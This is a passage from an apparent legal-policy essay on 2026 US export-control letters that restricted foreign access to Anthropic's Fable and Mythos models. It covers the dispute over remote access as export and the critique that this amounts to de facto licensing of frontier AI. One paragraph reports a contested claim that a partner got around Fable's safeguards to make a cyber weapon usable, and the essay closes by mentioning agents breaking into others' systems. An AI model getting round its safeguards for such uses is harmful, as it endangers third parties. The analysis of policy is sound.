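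Officials used an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, with no public consultation. The department had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter cited a 2018 statute allowing interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might be diverted to foreign military intelligence. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick said he feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models.

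The main legal dispute is over whether someone who uses a model remotely receives an export. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, concludes that they probably do not. The user sends a prompt and receives a reply, but never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. The department's published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as falling outside export controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend those controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

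The government's position has some support. Foreign laboratories can train models on another model's answers, so access may transfer part of the technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, adds that some answers, such as working instructions for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. He considers the legal framework plausible. Both arguments would better support an order aimed at particular users or outputs than one covering every foreigner. A Canadian colleague of an American customer, for example, has no obvious link to Chinese military intelligence. A customer with staff in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

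The facts were also in dispute. David Sacks, the White House's former AI chief, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said it had seen only a narrow technique that exposed minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own assessment. He also said other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The public cannot judge between these accounts because the government has not published its assessment.

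On June 26 a second letter let approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. According to the letter, Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" (quoted in Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The department ended the controls on June 30 (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic restored global access to Fable the next day, 19 days after the first letter.

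The letter was a very fast tool of oversight, and it could cover a whole model, while a taxi or medical regulator could have dealt only with one use. But it controlled who could use the models, although the stated problem was a weakness in the safeguards. Rozenshtein points out that a ban on foreign staff could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix such a weakness. The same power would not have prevented the July incidents either, because it does not stop American employees from testing a model on American servers.

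### Licensing without a licensing law

President Trump's executive order on frontier models, issued ten days before the letter, had disclaimed mandatory licensing. Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully create such a scheme without authority from an existing or new statute, and predicted that courts would quickly stop any attempt. That prediction remains largely untested because the department lifted the controls a week after the customer sued.

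Critics say the government has created a licensing system in practice. In Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad launch. From the political right, Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) similarly describes "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

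OpenAI called its limited release a short-term step, and the order leaves developers free to decline. But Kessler told lawmakers that companies which stay outside the voluntary process know his bureau has "tools at our disposal". That threat makes the process close to mandatory. For those two launches, at least, officials had most of the control a licence would give them, because they decided who could have the models and when.

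A licensing statute would normally add published criteria, a procedure and a right of appeal. The government reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August and did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen 2026) describes a lawsuit by the group Protect Democracy to obtain information about it. Rival AI developers cannot read the terms for releasing a model, whereas truckers could read the terms on which FMCSA allowed Aurora's beacons. The public also cannot check whether officials apply the release terms equally. Conner warns that an administration could give early access to its own party and not the opposition. He offers no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders could not easily detect it.

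Several members of Congress objected to the method. Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) asked in a letter whether the department would use the public rulemaking and interagency process in the 2018 statute if it planned to apply such controls generally. Defenders of the June letter can argue that a rulemaking takes months while a dangerous model can spread in hours, but that justifies a temporary order better than it justifies keeping the rules secret afterwards.

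Supporters of a dedicated frontier-AI law mostly accept that the government needs some power to stop a model. Conner would let the president temporarily restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic also supports a statutory power to block unsafe deployments. The government had just used this kind of power against the company without such a statute, though Rozenshtein notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a statutory power days before the letter arrived.

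Guha and colleagues argue for caution about licensing models because it is difficult to write a standard that makes sense for every use of a general-purpose model, and because the cost of compliance could protect the largest companies from competition, much as taxi medallions protected cab owners. These objections are stronger against a licence for every model than against a duty to report when an agent breaks into someone else's systems. A company with no such incidents to report would pay little to comply.
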